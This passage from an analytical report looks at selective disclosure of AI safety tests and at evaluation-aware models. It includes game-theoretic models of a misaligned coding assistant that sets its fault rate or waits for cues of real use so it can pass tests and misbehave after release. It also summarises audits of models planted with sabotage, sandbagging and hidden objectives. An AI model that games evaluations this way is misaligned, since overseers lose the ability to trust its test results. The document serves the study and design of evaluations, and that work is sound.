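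Developers who test only once also lose out if buyers don't know the number of attempts. Suppose half of developers test once and half test ten times, and all of them publish a single pass if they get one. A buyer who sees a published pass should then put the probability that the developer is unsafe at 23%. A buyer who accepts at most 20% would reject every developer, including those who tested once, for whom a pass implies a probability of only 15%.

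One solution is to make the number of attempts known. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that if everyone knows the maximum number of tests a sender could have run, the sender can prove it has hidden nothing by publishing that many results. Some of those tests can even be meaningless, because each one still leaves the sender with one fewer test that could have produced a hidden unfavourable result. For AI, an external evaluator that controlled access to the test could certify the number of attempts.

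The developer could also keep a log. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) studies a rule under which a sender that reveals one result must also reveal every earlier one, though it can hide later ones. This makes retrying much less attractive, because a developer that fails and then passes must show both results to reveal the pass. The probability that it is unsafe is then 68%, far higher than before it took any test.

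Without such a rule, publishing more passes helps less than one might expect. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, study people who receive evidence from their predecessors and choose what to pass on. Nobody knows how much evidence the predecessor had, so each good result suggests another run of bad ones that were withheld. When evidence rarely gets lost, people pass on only the most favourable kind. The running example has a simpler version of this effect. If a developer runs nine tests on average, with the exact number random and hidden, and publishes all its passes, each extra pass reduces the odds that it is unsafe by about 13%, compared with 58% if buyers could see every result.

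Buyers can also ask for more detail. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) shows that recording outcomes in finer categories never makes the reader worse off on average, and recommends that the reader accept only the most detailed experiment available. Someone buying an AI model could insist on results for every question and every attempt instead of one overall score.

All the calculations with repeated tests assume, as Dai and colleagues do, that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the test never detects the faults of 40% of unsafe models, however often the developer runs it, and always detects the faults of the other 60%. Ten attempts then give an unsafe developer no better chance than one, so selective publication does little damage. Publishing all ten results also does little good, because requiring eight passes in ten leaves the probability of "unsafe" at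 about 15%, the same as a single test.

Even a small blind spot makes repeated passes much less informative. If 10% of unsafe models have faults that the test can't detect, and the rest pass independently a third of the time, the average false pass rate is still 40%. But eight passes in ten now leave a probability of about 4%, eight times the figure for independent tests. Further repetition would barely reduce it, so buyers would learn more from a different test.

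### Choosing not to test

A developer can also avoid bad results by not testing for them. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will avoid testing only if the law requires it to disclose what it learns, a result they call paradoxical. According to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), the seller in their model chooses either to learn its product's quality and be able to prove it, or to learn nothing.

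A version of the scoring example shows how this can happen. Suppose the test costs 0.1 to run, publishing is free, and no developer knows its score in advance. If the law requires publication, buyers know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they pay it 0.5. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average but has to pay for the test, so no developer tests.

Suppose publication is voluntary. If buyers expected nobody to test, they would pay 0.5 to a developer that published no score. A developer could then run the test, publish a score above 0.5 and hide anything lower. It would get 0.75 on average half the time and 0.5 the other half, or 0.625 overall. That is 0.125 more than it would get without testing, and the test costs only 0.1. So developers start testing, and buyers become suspicious of those that publish nothing and pay them less, which gives other developers more reason to test.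 Eventually every developer tests and publishes. Buyers learn every score, and developers net 0.4 on average, compared with 0.5 if none of them had tested.

Testing attracts sellers here because they can hide a bad result. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that sellers would also avoid costly tests if buyers could always see which test a seller had chosen, even when the seller published nothing. A public register of tests could therefore discourage testing in the same way as a disclosure law.

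The example exaggerates the effect because in it a score changes only the price. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that gain something from testing even when they must publish the results, since a company that knows its product's risk can set a better price for it. Testing also costs some companies more than others. Some therefore test under either rule, but fewer test when disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, unravelling stops partway because a silent company might have found testing too expensive.

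AI developers have other reasons to test. They need to know what a model can do to sell it, and they may want to find faults before customers do. A disclosure rule is therefore unlikely to stop capability evaluations. It is more likely to discourage open-ended alignment tests, which could produce an embarrassing finding but would attract few customers if the result were clean.

### Letting the developer design the test

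Suppose a developer must publish its test result but can choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this problem with a prosecutor and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 30%, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, or 60% of defendants. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but convicting is still a reasonable response to the evidence.

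An AI developer can do the same to buyers who accept at most a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. If 30% of models are unsafe, the developer wants a test that every safe model passes and that as many unsafe ones as possible pass too. The highest false pass rate $f$ that buyers will tolerate satisfies

$$\frac{0.30f}{0.30f+0.70}=0.10$$

so $f$ is about 26%. About 78% of all models pass, compared with 70% under a perfect test. The buyers aren't fooled, since a pass really does mean a 10% risk. But they get no more safety than the minimum they would accept.

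Developers choose a better test when buyers are stricter. If buyers accept at most a 5% chance that a model that passed is unsafe, the developer's best test passes about 12% of unsafe models. If they accept at most 1%, it passes about 2%. A large customer or a regulator can therefore have considerable influence over the test without writing it, but they need to understand it well enough to know its false pass rate, which is hard to establish for an alignment evaluation.

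Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't conceal the result. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, let the sender choose its tests in private, run an unknown number of them and publish whichever results it likes. They show that this sender can often persuade readers as well as one who can't conceal results, though no better. In the example, suppose the number of attempts is random, with an average of ten, and the developer publishes a pass if it gets one. Buyers discount the pass accordingly, so to satisfy them the developer needs a test that an unsafe model passes on only 3.4% of attempts. An unsafe model still gets at least one pass about 26% of the time.

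So buyers may learn at least as much when developers publish selectively, as long as buyers expect it and developers respond with harder tests. But if a developer keeps an ordinary test with a 40% false pass rate and runs it ten times, a published pass is still almost worthless.

Dai and colleagues are less optimistic about decisions with a middle option. Suppose a regulator refuses a model if its chance of being safe is below one third, permits a limited release if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and permits a full release above that. If a public test puts the chance at one half, the developer gets a limited release and has a reason to run a conclusive test in private, then publish the result only if it is good. If the regulator thinks the developer could have done this, it should take the lack of further evidence as a bad sign and lower its estimate below one half. A public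 result that put the chance at three quarters would not raise this suspicion, because the developer would already have a full release.

The two theories differ partly in what a regulator may believe after an unexpected result. In their main result, Arieli and Stewart allow the regulator to distrust such a result however strong it is, which deters the developer from looking for one. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to accept conclusive evidence. This second assumption seems more realistic, and it implies that a public test is most credible when its result settles the decision.

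DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller that chooses both the test and whether to publish the result. A test may also produce no usable result, and the seller can always pretend that this happened. They find that the seller picks the test that, if buyers knew about it, would make them pay the least for a product with no published result. The seller does this because buyers can't see which test it chose when it publishes nothing. If they expected a different test, they would pay more for the product than if they knew the seller had used this one, and the seller could profit from the difference.

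This pushes sellers toward pass/fail tests that are too easy. In the scoring example, if half of tests produce a usable result, the developer would set the pass mark at 0.41, the same as Dye's cut-off. Prices would track quality most closely with a pass mark of about 0.62. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator impose a minimum standard. Developers that would have barely passed the easier test would then fail, and buyers would know more about the quality of those that passed.

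A developer with favorable private information about its model may choose a harder test. DeMarzo and colleagues describe an outcome in which sellers with good news choose the harder test and sellers with bad news choose the easier one, so the choice of test separates them before anyone sees a result. For this to happen in AI, developers must know something reliable about their own models, and buyers must know which tests are hard.

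Leaving the test's design to an outside company doesn't fully solve the problem. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a profit-maximising certifier prefers a design that leaves some sellers uninformed, which lets sellers hiding bad results pass as uninformed. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take, and unravelling would then lead sellers to disclose their results.

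### When to make disclosure compulsory

Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure helps buyers once a result exists, but they show that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, because the rule also affects how many developers test. Suppose 80 of 100 developers would test if they could keep bad results secret, only 30 would if they had to publish every result, and half of all tests give good results. Buyers would then see 40 good results and no bad ones under voluntary disclosure, compared with 15 of each under compulsory disclosure.

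Which rule is better depends on what people do with the results. For an ordinary product, the extra good news might be worth more because it helps customers find products they would enjoy. For AI models that could cause serious harm, 15 warnings are probably worth more than 25 extra reassurances. But under the voluntary rule, 40 developers privately know of a fault, and some might fix it. Polinsky and Shavell's comparison doesn't include such repairs.

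Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, favours compulsory disclosure for sellers because voluntary disclosure leads them to spend too much on acquiring information. The scoring example shows this waste, since each test costs 0.1 and only changes which developer gets the money. This is less of a concern for AI safety tests, which can change whether a company releases a model. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure gives the best possible outcome if buyers and sellers start out equally informed, but not if owners already know more about their assets. AI developers usually do know more, at least about how they trained their models.

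Developers' private knowledge of risk can also make ignorance a weaker excuse. Polinsky and Shavell note that if companies have different prior beliefs about their products' risks, buyers should infer that a company that chose not to test has a riskier product than average. Buyers would presumably suspect a developer that skipped a common sabotage test on a powerful model, but not one that failed to invent a new test.

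Compulsory disclosure discourages testing most when untested products still sell. In the running example, an untested developer has a 30% chance of being unsafe, so a buyer who accepts up to 40% will buy from it. If developers must publish their results, taking the test gains them nothing with this buyer and has a 21.5% chance of losing the sale. But if the buyer's limit is 20%, an untested developer can't sell to it, and taking the test gives a 78.5% chance of a sale. A regulator can put every developer in the second situation by refusing to approve untested models.

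A government could also require the tests directly. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should make them disclose everything they find. Real governments control only some of the testing. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. An AI rule would have the same gap, because it can list known sabotage tests but not tests for a fault that nobody has thought of yet. If disclosure were mandatory, a developer that found such a fault through its own research would have to publish it, while a competitor that never looked would have nothing to report. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller can escape liability either by disclosing what it learns or by not learning it.

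The rule also has to be enforceable. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state has some chance of discovering whether a company holds a result. For AI, that would require access to test logs, reports from employees, or an external evaluator that keeps its own copy of the results. Without any of these, a developer that disliked a result could claim that it never ran the test. Dye's model would then apply again, and the law would raise the share of published results only to the extent that developers feared getting caught.

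## Theory: tests of models that may act differently when tested

The calculations so far gave each test a fixed false pass rate. The rate may not be fixed for a model that can recognise a test, because the model's behaviour can depend on what a pass would lead to. A misaligned model that cares only about what happens after release will behave well in every test it recognises and misbehave afterwards. Aligned models also behave well in these tests, so a pass is no evidence of alignment.

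Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, note that such a test can still set a lower limit on ability, since a model that wrote secure code in a test is able to write it. The test can't set an upper limit, because a model may hold back. Words like "cares" are shorthand, as the argument only needs a model that acts as if it had goals, like the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did when it detected an emissions test.

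### What evaluation awareness means formally

The formal definition of evaluation awareness is about behaviour, not about what a model notices. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal $Z$ that carries information about the evaluation $E$:

$$I(Z;E)>0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero if the signal doesn't help predict whether an interaction is a test. The signal may be weak, and the model need not mention it. By this definition, a model that remarks on being in a test and then acts as it would have anyway is not evaluation-aware. Researchers who measure awareness therefore have to choose what to count. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between what models represent internally, what they say, and what changes their output. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation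 Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicions that models raise unprompted from their answers when asked.

A model's behaviour may depend on the signal because it pursues different goals in tests and in use, or just because its training generalised badly beyond test-like prompts. Santos-Grueiro points out that these two causes look the same during the test. He calls a hypothesis about a model's alignment verifiable only if no other hypothesis implies the same distribution of test results. If behaviour can depend on $Z$, the hypothesis that the model is aligned is not verifiable, since a model that complies only in tests would produce the same results.

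That rules out certainty, but a pass can still be good evidence. Suppose half of all models are misaligned, and one in ten of those recognises every test and passes. If the tests catch the other nine and every aligned model passes, the probability that a model that passes is misaligned is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Repeating the tests can't lower this probability, as with the blind spots in the previous section. The 9% also depends on the one-in-ten guess, which the tests can't check.

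### A thousand tests of a coding assistant

Kovařík and colleagues work through an example in which a company has built a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned assistant would rather write code with security holes once it is in use. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it finds no faults, and then uses it 10,000 times.

The simplest safety argument assumes that a misaligned assistant has a fixed fault rate, such as 1%. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is then $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If the odds of misalignment were 50:50 before testing, a clean record reduces them to less than 1 in 20,000. A misaligned assistant that passed would still produce about 100 faults in 10,000 uses.

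Now suppose the assistant's fault rate adapts to the company's rule. It can't distinguish tests from use or remember earlier tests, so it must have the same fault rate $p$ in both. Count a fault in use as worth 1 to it, a refusal to release as 0, and compliance in use as $u$, which is below 1. With $N$ tests, its expected payoff is

$$(1-p)^N\times\big[p+(1-p)u\big]\times 10{,}000$$

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the bracket is the average value of each use. Writing $c=1-p$ for the compliance rate, the assistant maximises $c^N-(1-u)c^{N+1}$. The derivative is zero when $N=(N+1)(1-u)c$. A rate can't exceed 1, so the best compliance rate is

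$$c^*=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{1}{1-u}\right\}$$

If compliance is worth nothing to the assistant, $u$ is 0 and its best fault rate is 1 in 1,001. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability $(1000/1001)^{1000}$, or about 37%, and a pass leaves this probability of misalignment:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.37}{0.5\times0.37+0.5}\approx0.27$$

That is far worse than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that passes now produces about 10 faults in use instead of 100, because a higher fault rate would have made it too likely to fail.

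The 27% depends heavily on the assumption that compliance is worth exactly nothing:

| Value of compliance, $u$ | Fault rate | Chance of passing | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Faults in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.09% | 0.002% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.20% | 14% | 12% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.10% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 38% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0 |

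Between the top and bottom rows, $u$ changes by only about 1% of the value of a single fault, yet this turns a nearly conclusive test into an uninformative one. Nobody can measure a model's preferences that finely. The 50% in the bottom row is less alarming than it looks, because although the assistant may well be misaligned, it never writes a faulty line as long as it really can't distinguish tests from use.

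The rule of rejecting any assistant that produces a fault also assumes that aligned assistants never make mistakes. If an aligned assistant accidentally writes vulnerable code once in 1,001 tasks, it too passes only 37% of the time, so a clean record does not distinguish it from the adapting assistant in the middle row. The company would have to allow some faults and work out which were deliberate.

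Some harm may not look like a fault. Kovařík and colleagues add an action called "pretend", with which a misaligned model serves its goals as well as it can without any risk of detection. A misaligned model that has this option never simply complies, and evaluators cannot distinguish pretending from complying with any number of tests, because they see the same thing in both cases.

### When more tests stop helping

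At $u=0$, running more tests barely changes the assistant's chance of passing. It is 37% with 100, 1,000 or a million tests, because the fault rate falls as the number of tests rises. The extra tests reduce harm in use but don't catch more misaligned assistants. More tests catch more of them if $u$ is negative, but if $u$ is positive, a long enough series of tests leads to full compliance and catches none.

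Recognition makes this worse. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a model that sometimes gets conclusive proof of whether it is in a test or in use, and otherwise learns nothing. Let $q$ be the chance that a given use provides such proof. A misaligned model could comply everywhere else and misbehave only with proof that it is in use, which would make each use worth $q+(1-q)u$ to it on average. More tests can push its chance of passing towards zero only if

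$$q+(1-q)u<0$$

Adding tests stops helping once a misaligned model would gain from being released even if it misbehaved only when certain that it was in use rather than being tested.

Suppose $u$ is 0 and 1% of uses are recognisable. Given 1,000 tests, the assistant complies in all of them and passes, then produces about 100 faults in use. A model with a fixed 1% fault rate would produce as many faults in use, but the tests would almost certainly have caught it. If the assistant loses as much utility from complying as it gains from a fault ($u=-1$), adding tests helps as long as fewer than half of all uses are recognisable.

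Recognisable tests do less damage than recognisable uses. Suppose 90% of the tests are recognisable as tests, no use is recognisable as a use, and $u$ is 0. By the same analysis, the assistant still passes only 37% of the time. Its fault rate on the remaining tests and in use rises to 1%, because only 100 tests discourage faults, so an assistant that passes produces 100 faults in use instead of 10. The company wastes money on the recognisable tests and loses some safety, but the other tests still catch misaligned assistants. An evaluator should therefore worry most about features of real use that never appear in any test.

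Cues that only suggest to a model whether it is being tested are easier to overcome. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will catch almost every misaligned model if each cue the model can see has at least some minimum chance of appearing in a test, and if the model would rather not be released than always comply. The number of tests needed can be large, though. If $u=-1$ and a model guesses correctly 99% of the time, in tests and in use, with independent errors, it passes 100 tests 37% of the time and 1,000 tests 0.2% of the time. Each tenfold cut in the model's errors requires about ten times as many tests, so if it guesses correctly 99.9% of the time, the same two pass rates require 1,000 and 10,000 tests.

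### Screening a model or disciplining it

Chen and colleagues also ask whether a developer should always want to keep a misaligned model out of use. In their model, the developer gains $G$ if a released model takes the good action and loses 1 if it takes the bad one. A misaligned model gains $R$ from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. Both get 0 if there is no release. ($R$ corresponds to $-1/u$ in the coding example.)

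The developer would knowingly release a misaligned model only if it took the good action at least $1/(G+1)$ of the time. The misaligned model gains from release only if it has to take the good action less than $R/(R+1)$ of the time. Some rate suits both of them only if

$$\frac{R}{R+1}>\frac{1}{G+1},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad R>\frac1G$$

Below the line $R=1/G$, the developer does best by screening out misaligned models. Above it, the developer can do better by disciplining them, which means releasing them under a rule that makes them behave well often enough to be worth having.

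Here is one invented case on each side of the line, with a 50% chance of misalignment:

| | $G=1$, $R=0.5$ (screen) | $G=4$, $R=1$ (discipline) |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour the developer needs | 50% | 20% |
| Most the misaligned model will accept | 33% | 50% |
| Developer's payoff from releasing untested | 0 | 1.5 |
| Payoff from releasing only aligned models | 0.5 | 2 |
| Best possible payoff | 0.5 | 2.75 |

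In the screening case, the developer runs $N$ tests and releases the model only if it takes the good action in all of them. A misaligned model does best by taking the good action at a rate of $\frac{N}{N+1}\times\frac13$. With one test it passes 17% of the time, and with three tests it passes 1.6% of the time. Three tests give the developer a payoff of 0.496, compared with zero without testing.

In the disciplining case, the developer runs many tests and releases any model that takes the good action in at least a set share of them, just under half. The misaligned model takes the good action just often enough to qualify. Since it does so at the same rate in tests and in use, it also behaves well about half the time after release, and the developer's payoff approaches 2.75.

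Proposition 1 of the paper is that the developer can get as close as it likes to the best possible payoff in both cases if it runs enough tests and keeps to its rule, and if the model can't tell whether it is being tested. The number of tests needed grows with the model's interest in release. At $R=1{,}000$, a misaligned model passes 1,000 tests 14% of the time, and it takes about 3,600 tests to bring that below 1%.

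Disciplining would be reckless for severe harms. If one bad action does 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, $G$ is 0.001. The developer would need the model to behave well 99.9% of the time, and $R$ would have to exceed 1,000 for a misaligned model to do so. Disciplining makes more sense for small, repeated harms, such as bugs that a reviewer can fix.

### Why the developer has to keep its word

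The 2.75 in the disciplining case depends on a threat to withhold any model that does badly in the tests. But a misaligned model that behaves well half the time is worth 1.5 to the developer, so the developer would want to release it whatever the tests found. If the developer would not carry out the threat, the misaligned model has no reason to behave well.

Proposition 2 describes what remains possible when the developer can't commit in advance. In the screening case, the same strict rule still works, because the developer doesn't want to release the model after a fault. In the disciplining case, the payoff falls to 2, the same as if the developer released only aligned models. With these numbers, a single test is enough. The developer releases any model that passes and 1 in 11 that fail. The misaligned model behaves well 20% of the time, which makes releasing it worth exactly zero to the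 developer, so the developer loses nothing by sometimes releasing a model that fails.

These results rely on an evaluator being able to start every test from the same saved copy of the model. Unlike a job applicant, the model then has no memory of earlier tests. Proposition 3 covers noisy cues and assumes that the developer can commit. Propositions 4 and 5 cover a model that remembers earlier tests and can count how many tasks it has had.

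The developer can keep such a model uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. In the screening case, suppose every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. A misaligned model gains nothing by waiting, so it takes the bad action in its first task. The developer catches it unless the number drawn was zero, which happens 1 time in 100. According to Proposition 4, this method also approaches the best possible payoff in both cases if the developer can commit to it.

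However, a developer that drew zero would have to release an untested model and would be tempted to draw again. Proposition 5 shows that without commitment, testing a model with full memory is useless. The developer might run only up to some maximum number of tests, and after that many the model knows that its next task is real. The developer foresees the bad action that follows, so it releases the model at that point only if it would have released it untested. The developer's equilibrium payoff is therefore never better than without tests: 0 in the screening case and 1.5 in the disciplining case.

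Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the company is committed to withholding the assistant after one fault in 1,000 tests. A real company might have spent a great deal on development and have customers waiting. If the assistant behaves as if the company will make exceptions, the calculation no longer applies.

### Reducing what the model can detect

Evaluators could instead try to remove the cues. Santos-Grueiro's *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses "regime" for whether a model is in a test or in use, and "regime leakage" for the cues that reveal it. The paper defines the policy risk gap as the difference between a model's expected harm in tests and in use, and gives this limit:

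$$\text{gap}\le B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

$B$ is the greatest possible harm from one interaction, $Z$ is everything the model has seen in that interaction, and $R$ here is the regime. If $Z$ contains no information about $R$, then $I$ is zero and the model's expected harm must be the same in both regimes.

Suppose that tests and uses are equally common and that the only cue is right 60% of the time. The information is then about 0.02 nats, which limits the gap to 20% of $B$. A cue that is right 90% of the time raises the limit to 86%. To guarantee a gap of at most 1% of $B$, the cue could be right no more than 50.5% of the time. A model can also combine weak cues over a long interaction. The majority of 25 independent cues, each right 60% of the time, is right about 85% of the time.

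The formula is stated generally, but its proof assumes that tests and uses are equally likely and that the same action does equal harm in both. If only 1 interaction in 1,000 is a test and the model recognises every one, the information $I$ is below 0.01 and the formula gives a limit of 13%, although the true gap could be 100%. Nobody can measure $I$ for long conversations, and the author says the result is not a safety guarantee.

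The paper also tests a training method meant to make models less sensitive to the regime. A small classifier predicts the regime from the model's internal activations, and the training penalises the model when the prediction is correct. This suppressed planted faults in two families of open models, but the models' behaviour did not closely follow whether the classifier could detect the cue. In one experiment, which used a Qwen model trained to agree with false claims when talking to a flat-Earther, the classifier stopped detecting the cue well before the model stopped agreeing. In other experiments, models stopped writing insecure code although the classifier could still detect the cue that had triggered it. So an evaluator can't treat the classifier's failure to detect a cue as proof that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

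### Selection without planning

Models may come to act differently in tests without planning to. If a developer trains many candidates and keeps those that pass, the misaligned models it keeps will mostly be ones whose faults don't appear in tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies what happens when this selection continues over generations.

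The simulation contains no language models. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Models with better scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. When scores and true value were unrelated, about 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive, and when they matched perfectly, none did. Yet the final test scores were almost the same in both cases, at around 0.4, so someone who saw only the scores couldn't have known which population was harmful.

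In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Selection may not have caused all of that increase, because the other clusters can also contain harmful beliefs that score well.

Truong and colleagues found that shifting private questions towards gaps in a test reduced the loss from training to the test. Eicher's results are less encouraging. Updating the questions alone lowered the models' average true value. Making scores track true value more closely reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with random variation between generations reduced the share by about 9 points without a detectable loss in scores. These numbers come from one set of assumptions about abstract beliefs, so they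 are little guide to how fast real models might change. The more general lesson that rising scores can't show whether a test still measures the right thing doesn't depend on them.

### From the model's type to the developer's

An evaluator can erase a model's memory between tests, but not a company's. A developer usually knows which accounts belong to evaluators and when an inspection will take place, so it resembles the model with full memory in Proposition 5. An inspector who buys access as an ordinary customer makes the developer less sure when it is being tested. Companies also differ from the models in Chen and colleagues' theory because a regulator can fine them. Fees and penalties can therefore help separate careful developers from careless ones even when developers recognise every test.

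In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) says a model has a defeat device if something in the input distinguishes tests from use, the model's behaviour changes with it in an undeclared way, and the change improves the test result. A model that openly refuses a suspicious request doesn't qualify. The definition deliberately ignores intent, so it covers both devices that a developer built and devices that emerged from training. Finding a defeat device therefore doesn't by itself show that the developer intended it.

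If a model behaves differently when tested, that is strong evidence against its developer if the developer built the behaviour in on purpose, and weaker but still useful evidence if it emerged from training. In the first section's example of careful and careless developers, if an investigator finds that a model is misaligned and that nobody intended it, the probability that its developer is careless rises from 30% to 68%. But if every misaligned model detects the tests and passes them, a pass leaves that probability at 30%.

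The developer also chooses how realistic the tests are. An unsafe developer can benefit from tests that its model recognises without ever training the model to cheat, and it may not know that the model recognises them. In DeMarzo and colleagues' analysis, sellers preferred tests that were too easy. An informed buyer might spot such a test from its pass mark, but an unrealistic alignment test can contain thousands of difficult scenarios and still be easy to pass. Buyers therefore need to know how closely the scenarios resemble real use as well as how many there were.

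## Experiments with models whose faults are known or suspected

The earlier calculations used invented false pass rates. To measure a real rate, researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often they miss it. Some studies also include clean models without identifying them, which shows how often auditors raise false alarms. A regulator needs both rates, because an auditor who called every model faulty would have a false pass rate of zero.

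### How many planted faults auditors find

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method that works only half the time would succeed for at least three of four teams in 31% of such experiments.

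People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could start afresh each time, and published the results in July 2025 in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent working alone found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop it.

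A second agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, found 7 of 10 other planted behaviours, but people had to pick them out from many suspicious transcripts. The agent with the easiest task knew which behaviour to look for and had to write a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

AuditBench has a much larger sample. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models, which rarely admit to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool.

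Those rates are generous, because the agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. A regulator could hardly act on a list of ten possible faults. The benchmark also has no clean models, so it can't be used to measure a false alarm rate. If we assume, optimistically, that a clean model would always pass, then a pass from an auditor that finds 35.5% of faults would lower the probability that a model is faulty from 30% to 22%. With a detection rate of 58%, a pass would lower it to 15%, about the same as in the first invented example.

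Sabotage is a more serious fault than flattery, and auditors have done better at finding it when the model doesn't try to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two clean versions and ran a light version of Anthropic's usual alignment audit, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge all five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model.

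The automated auditor did much worse without him. It identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report or scores. It had correctly flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, including explicit statements of intent, but this evidence was lost when it summarised and averaged the results. Outsiders who see only summary scores could miss a blatant saboteur for the same reason.

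### False alarms and likelihood ratios

The hidden-objective audit had no clean models for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute included some in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a capability test than it could (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared two sandbaggers and three clean models, and gave two of the clean models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They had the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but could not train the models further.

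The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers, but it also flagged all three clean models with more than 90% confidence, and the only model it recommended deploying was the other sandbagger. One of the clean models was a copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. The team had expected a more capable model and found this one's clumsiness suspicious. The game's rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably overstated its confidence, but its deployment recommendation would still have been wrong.

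In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one of the clean models. But it lowered its estimate for the other sandbagger from 93% to 49%, which counted as a miss and left it with two correct out of five. An earlier trial game with simpler models had gone better, with one of two sandbaggers caught and no false alarms.

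A likelihood ratio puts these results on a common scale. It is the probability of a result for a faulty model divided by the probability of the same result for a clean one. Multiplying the prior odds of a fault by this ratio gives the new odds, so a pass with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. In the first section's example, the ratio for a pass was 0.40/0.95, or 0.42.

The experiments include too few models for the raw counts to be reliable, because zero false alarms in two models would imply that a flag is never wrong. The table therefore adds one imaginary flag and one imaginary pass to each group of models, a standard correction for small samples.

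| Audit | Faulty models caught | Clean models flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for a pass | Probability of a fault after a pass (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 21% |
| Sandbagging, final game without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 52% |
| Sandbagging, final game with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 35% |
| Overt sabotage, human with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3.2 | 0.27 | 10% |

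These results are rough indications at best. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. The sabotage result is also uncertain, because an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

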